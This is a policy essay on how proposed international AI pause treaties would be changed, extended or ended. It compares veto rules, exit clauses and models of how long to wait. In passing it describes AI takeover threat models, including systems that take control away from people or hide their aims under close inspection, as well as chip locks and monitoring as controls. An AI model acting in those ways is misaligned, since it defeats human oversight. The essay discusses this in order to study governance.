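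Finke prefers conditions for scaling up that depend on how well the world has prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. He rates such progress as the most accurate sign that scaling up is safe, but harder to verify than a calendar date. Scher and colleagues have similar conditions in mind, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe. But under their draft, the United States and China would both have to agree that the field had succeeded. A state that wanted to keep the cap could go on asking for more evidence, as opponents of whaling did for decades.

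### Leaving the agreement

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | How long it lasts | Leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years' notice by one state ends it for all | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
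| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | No state has left |
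| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985 and 1987) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | No state has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Extended once, now expired |
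| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events | No state has left |

Finke gives six months as the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.

New START is the closest match to a pause between two rivals that expires by default. The United States and Russia agreed in 2021 to extend it for five years. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, and the treaty later ended. Either government could have prevented an extension by doing nothing, which is the weakness of a fixed term. An unlimited term offers little protection against a powerful state that wants to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had an unlimited term,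 but the United States withdrew after President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

The treaties that no state has left are weaker evidence for a durable pause. No state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty that prohibits them, so its members give up much less than the leading AI powers would under a pause. States can also stay in a treaty without complying. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted emission plans due in February.

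Without an exit clause, every party would have a legal veto over ending the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties to a treaty without such a clause can normally end it only if they all consent. A state can't withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

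Because of the same danger, Finke recommends letting a party leave with four months' notice, which is long enough for it to respond to a new data centre elsewhere. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 70 percent of the notice periods were at least that long. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a state would lose far more by leaving. It must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, other members may still sabotage or attack its facilities if it tries to build superintelligence. In the council of three, C stopped threatening to leave once its loss from leaving would exceed three steps of the cap. Terms like these could easily impose a loss that large if the other states could enforce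 them.

It is doubtful that they could, because a state that had decided to build superintelligence would have no reason to disable its chips first. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which accepted sanctions and kept its nuclear programme. They suggest some physical safeguards that their draft doesn't require. Governments could install switches that let each destroy the other's ability to use its chips, or require locks that let chips run only while several countries keep approving their use. With such locks, a state that left would lose its computing power by default, and the others wouldn't have to agree on an attack.

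### Proposals without a full voting rule

Some plans set a cap without specifying how governments would change it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets an initial cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and a party can leave six months after giving notice. Members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but the text has no rule for voting on it. If they decided by consensus, as many treaty conferences try to, every member would have a veto and the cap would probably stay unchanged.

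Miotti and Wasil expect dangerous systems to need less computation over time, so their treaty would need regular cuts to its compute cap to stay effective. The treaty would eventually leave these decisions to an international agency, which members would promise to negotiate after signing. The agency could adjust the cap, or lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superintelligent AI safely. Until the states agreed to create the agency, the original cap would apply, so a state that liked a cap of 10²⁴ would have a reason to delay the talks. Once the agency existed, it would be the only veto player on the cap, so veto player theory could not predict its choice.

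*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers must meet further requirements above a threshold of computation. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, states have the final responsibility for enforcing it, including pausing a model's development where necessary. By default, then, large training runs can continue unless somebody stops them. If that decision lies with the government of the country where the developer is based, no other member can veto scale-up, and the government keenest on AI will determine how fast it proceeds. Other members could slow scale-up there only by putting pressure on that government from outside.

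OpenAI's leaders have called for an international body but left nearly all of these matters open. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposes an organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development "when needed", but it names no members or voting rule. A month earlier, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). US leadership might mean a larger vote, the right to write proposals, or only chairing meetings.

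The phrase "when needed" suggests that development would continue until the organisation acted. If so, giving the United States and China vetoes would protect scale-up, because either could block a slowdown by refusing to agree that it was needed. The same two states would hold vetoes under MIRI's November draft, but with the opposite effect.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *AI policy window* called on governments to set shared safety standards for when and how development should slow or stop. If development stopped automatically when a standard was not met, the two vetoes would keep the halt in place instead. If the failure only required governments to hold a meeting, development would still continue when they disagreed.

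### A wait that ends and a block that does not

Amodei's plan for American law, published in November 2026, contains two kinds of restriction with opposite defaults. Lifland (2026) quotes the wording of both in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

The first is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The wait then ends automatically unless a government agency uses its power to extend it, so inaction by the agency favors people who want faster progress.

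The second is a government power to block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The government has to act to impose a block, which then stays until the government lifts it, because the principle contains no time limit. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process might let a developer appeal, which would give a court or review board some power to end a block. If the officials in charge could not agree, they would neither impose new blocks nor lift existing ones.

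A single government can still lift its own block quickly, since no other state has to consent. The Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* describes how, in 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls, and most users regained access the next day. The order concerned the use of finished models, not training, but an international council would have found it much harder to reverse a decision that quickly.

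The waiting period would work more like the treaty schedule in which the cap rose every year without a vote. A developer that had to wait 60 to 90 days after each major model could complete at most four to six cycles a year. Progress would be delayed but would continue, and the plan would let the developer start a larger training run during the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from his group's model, and the range is wide. The estimates are also based on a wait after every small improvement, whereas the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer might be able to avoid some waits by improving its models in smaller steps.

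Once such a law was in force, the agency could lengthen the wait without new legislation. If Congress and the president disagreed about the longer wait, a law to shorten it would be hard to pass. Disagreement among the veto players would thus give the agency more freedom, although a president with the power to dismiss the agency's head could still influence its decisions.

### The proposals compared

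The predictions below assume that members comply and that they disagree about how strict the limit should be.

| Proposal | Who can block a looser limit | Who proposes changes | What applies without a decision | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: the cap | United States or China | Technical body | The cap of 10²⁴ stays, and emergency changes lapse after 30 days | The written cap stays, while better methods loosen its effect |
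| Scher and colleagues: runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ | An American or Chinese inspector | The state reporting the run | The run doesn't start | The more cautious government sets the working limit |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | No single state | Secretariat | The cap of 10²⁴ stays, but silence for 30 days approves a smaller run | The cap follows the middle member and can move both ways |
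| Finke | No single state after year five, unless all accept conditions | New organisation | The agreement ends after five years | The major power that minds a lapse least sets the terms, or the pause ends |
| Miotti and Wasil | Not stated, later the agency | Members, later the agency | The cap of 10²⁴ stays | The cap stays until the agency exists, and then depends on the agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Probably the developer's own government | Not stated | Development continues if it meets the requirements | The government keenest on AI sets the pace |
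| Altman and Pachocki | Not stated | Not stated | Development apparently continues | Vetoes, if there are any, protect scale-up |
| Amodei: waiting period | The agency, by extending the wait | The agency | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days | Progress continues in delayed steps |
| Amodei: power to block | The US government | The US government | An existing block stays, and no new one begins | Depends on one government and can change quickly |

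## Whether a pause that is hard to lift is desirable

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could prolong a pause for as long as it liked. Whether that is desirable depends on whether lifting the pause too early would be worse than lifting it too late, which can't be settled using veto player theory.

### The case for a rule that is hard to change

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the dangers they list, including mass unemployment and AI-assisted wars. Their main reason for a halt is the danger that AI systems will become capable enough to take control away from people permanently. By contrast, the council can still raise a cap that has been too low for ten years.

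Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train such a system. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Aaron Scher gives this as a reason to stop soon instead of scaling up until close to the dangerous level. Stopping late would also require more intrusive controls, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police how people use it as well as what developers train.

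The draft accepts a halt of "potentially decades". It says five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It also predicts that even if alignment turned out to be easy, governments would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. According to the draft, an agreement designed for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one later.

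A long agreement isn't automatically the cautious choice for someone who worries about lifting the pause too late as well as too early. Either the United States or China could veto an early end to a long agreement, just as either could veto the extension of a five-year one. The long agreement therefore guards against lifting the pause too early, while the short one guards against lifting it too late.

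Vetoes can also help rivals trust each other to hold back. Suppose a state gains 3 units if it and its rival both hold back for ten years, loses 5 if it holds back and the rival resumes, and gains nothing if neither holds back. It will agree to a pause only if it thinks the chance of the rival resuming is below 37.5 percent. If the rival could lift its own limit by an ordinary domestic decision, such as one following an election, that chance might be 50 percent. If the rival had to get the other state's consent or openly break a treaty, the chance might be 20 percent. The state would agree to pause only in the second case. A veto may therefore make the pause possible, even though it will annoy both governments later.

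This supports giving each rival a veto over the other's scale-up. It doesn't support giving vetoes to thirty more states, since their consent would add little to the trust between the two rivals. It also doesn't require an open-ended pause, because two states can bind each other as firmly for five years as for fifty. As noted earlier, though, a government may refuse to join a pause that its rival could prolong indefinitely.

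### Pauses that outlast their purpose

Critics have warned that a pause meant to be short could become indefinite. The history of temporary halts is mixed. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within about two years. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the halt in 2017. But when Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, they never restarted. No foreign government had a veto over that decision, so a temporary halt can become permanent even without an international voting rule that makes it hard to lift.

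A pause on AI would be especially easy to extend if members insisted on proof of safety before lifting it. One of the main fears about advanced AI is that a system might hide its aims even under close inspection, so a delegate could correctly object every year that no such proof existed. Waiting could also make lifting the pause more frightening, because developers might by then be ready for a very large jump in scale.

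Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how a body could postpone AI for ever without anyone wanting a permanent ban. The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and want to wait a few decades. After those decades, a new generation would hold the same offices and have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases. He is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing, and the council fits that description.

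A long pause may also need harsher enforcement than a short one, because better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers and monitoring training runs could enable authoritarian abuse. They consider the current course worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Some critics think that holding a pause for more than a few decades would require something close to a global police state.

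If states refused to go that far, the pause would presumably collapse. Critics often predict both that a pause will last for ever and that it will fall apart. These predictions can be compatible, because a veto blocks the lawful way out of a pause but doesn't stop a state from leaving or cheating. If the members can't agree to lift the pause when the time comes, one of them is more likely to end it by breaking the treaty, and the others will then scale up in a hurry.

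### Slowing down instead

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He doesn't specify how long a pause he has in mind, which matters because a six-month pause would delay progress in medicine and science far less than a thirty-year one.

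Amodei's first reason applies mainly to a pause that China didn't join. Scher and colleagues would agree, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A council that included both countries would answer much of this objection if its inspections worked. His third reason depends on evidence, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers go about it. This supports care and a slower pace, which he favors, but it doesn't show that a pause would be a bad way to get them.

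Plan A, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lies between these positions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They would pause in the mid-2030s, at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment. Larsen, who helped present the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a year.

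The plan's supporters don't want to go much slower than that because they doubt any deal would last. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, held for barely two years once it was in force. They also assume a cheating government could hide about 1.5 percent of its computing power, and estimate that it would need a little over a decade to gain a decisive advantage with it. Meanwhile, training would get cheaper, and the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

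Plan A is also dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the problem that computing power would pile up while software stood still, so if the deal broke down, an explosive race could follow within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow the plan, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. Scher and colleagues regard a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Kokotajlo claims only that the alternatives to the plan are worse.

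### An exit plan, or a body that could write one

Readers of the draft by Scher and colleagues, including some who favour Plan A, have argued about whether it contains an exit plan. Critics object that the draft would slow the research any exit depends on. They want alignment researchers to work with the most capable models people can safely contain, because such models make better research assistants and test subjects. They accept that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it definitely will.

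Defenders of the draft point out that it creates a body with the power to change the limits. The body could approve a system once researchers made a credible case that it was safe, and researchers who needed more computing power for a safety experiment could ask for an exception. The defenders see little use in a more detailed plan, since the people making the decision would know far more than anyone does today. The critics answer that a body that approved development step by step would be carrying out something very like Plan A, so it might as well start preparing for that now.

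A body that could write an exit plan is better than none, but the more cautious of the two governments would still decide when the pause ended. Listing conditions in the treaty wouldn't help much if the same two governments had to certify that developers had met them.

A firmer exit plan would also specify what happens if the governments disagree. For instance, an expert panel could certify that a set of tests had gone well, and the cap would then rise tenfold unless both governments objected within 90 days. This would make it much harder for one government to prolong the pause out of habit or self-interest. It would also remove the protection that the draft is mainly meant to provide, because the panel could be wrong, or one government could pressure its members. Making a justified exit easier seems to make a mistaken one easier too, unless the panel is much better than the governments at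 telling them apart.

### How long to wait

Part of this disagreement can be made exact. A member should prefer to wait another year as long as

(fall in risk during the year) × (loss from a catastrophe) > (benefit given up by waiting).

Suppose every state on the council agrees that scaling up now would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The risk is then 32 percent after one year and 25.6 percent after two. States A and C would each lose 100 units in a catastrophe. For each year of delay, A forgoes 1 unit of benefits and C forgoes 2, because C has the most valuable AI companies.

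In the first year the risk falls by 8 percentage points, which is worth 8 units to each state, so both want to wait. The gain then shrinks every year. The eighth year of waiting would be worth only 1.7 units, less than the 2 that C gives up, so C wants to scale up after seven years, once the risk is below 10 percent. A wants to wait for ten years, until the risk is below 5 percent.

| Risk now | Share of the risk removed each year | How long C wants to wait | How long A wants to wait |
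|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 7 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 20% | 4 years | 7 years |
| 4% | 20% | Not at all | Not at all |
| 40% | 50% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 40% | 4% | Not at all | 12 years |

The second row shows why better evidence alone may not lead the two states to agree. If new tests convinced both that the risk was only 20 percent, each would want to scale up three years earlier, and they would still be three years apart. They could use the tests to estimate how soon the risk will fall to 10 or 5 percent, but not to decide which of those risks is worth taking. Evidence would end the dispute only if it showed that the risk was already below 5 percent.

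Faster safety research does more to narrow the gap. If it removed half of the remaining risk each year, A and C would want to end the pause only one year apart. If it removed just 4 percent a year, C would not want to wait at all, while A would want to wait twelve years. The draft's critics have a point here, because a pause that slowed safety research could make the members disagree more about when to end it.

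This rule covers only the timing of scale-up. If the risk stayed at 40 percent, waiting would achieve nothing, and each state would have to decide whether to take that risk or give up on scale-up. The example also assumes that neither state worries about its position in later votes. Such a worry could make A hold out even longer.

In the first row, if the cap stays in force until both states agree to raise it, the pause lasts ten years. If both states must agree to renew the pause each year, C can end it after seven. With side payments, they could settle on eight. Compared with a ten-year pause, A would lose about 0.4 units and C would gain about 1.6, so C could compensate A and still be better off.

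### The same calculation with human lives

Bostrom applies this reasoning to the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

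Most people would rather wait for a lower risk than accept 97 percent, so he also works out the best launch date. His formula implies that people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5 percent), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07 percent) and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 10.5 percent and the answer is a risk of about 19 percent. Faster research lowers the acceptable risk, because each further year of waiting achieves more.

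Two people who accept all these figures can still want very different dates. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compare someone who values all future years of life equally with someone who discounts them by 3 percent a year. Both start from a 50 percent risk.

| Share of the risk removed each year | All years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
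| 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29.1 years |

The person who cares less about the future wants to wait longer because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting shrinks it a great deal, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is immediate. If life after a launch would also be much better than life now, heavier discounting can have the opposite effect.

Bostrom also points out that, other things equal, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than people who are young and comfortable. Delegates to a council would tend to be comfortable, but they would be voting on behalf of many people who are not.

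The biggest limitation of these results is that they count only people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in the risk. Bostrom wrote, in reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. Two members could agree on every fact about AI and still vote differently for decades if only one of them gave great weight to future people.

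Even when future people are counted, waiting carries risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against other threats to humanity that accumulate in the meantime. In that model, it is best to wait until the proportional yearly improvement in AI safety has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

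All of these examples assume that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom expects progress to speed up sharply once developers have the finished system to study, and to slow down again once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system is finished and then pausing for a few months to a few years. Scher and colleagues advise nearly the reverse. They want to stop well before such a system exists, because they doubt that anyone could recognise when developers had built one or control it afterwards.

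Evidence could help with this part of the dispute. If safety research on today's models speeds up as models become more capable, that supports a later and shorter pause. If developers keep discovering dangerous abilities only after training, a concern raised in the draft, that supports an earlier one. But a government that stood to gain from an early scale-up would probably ask for less of this evidence than one that didn't.
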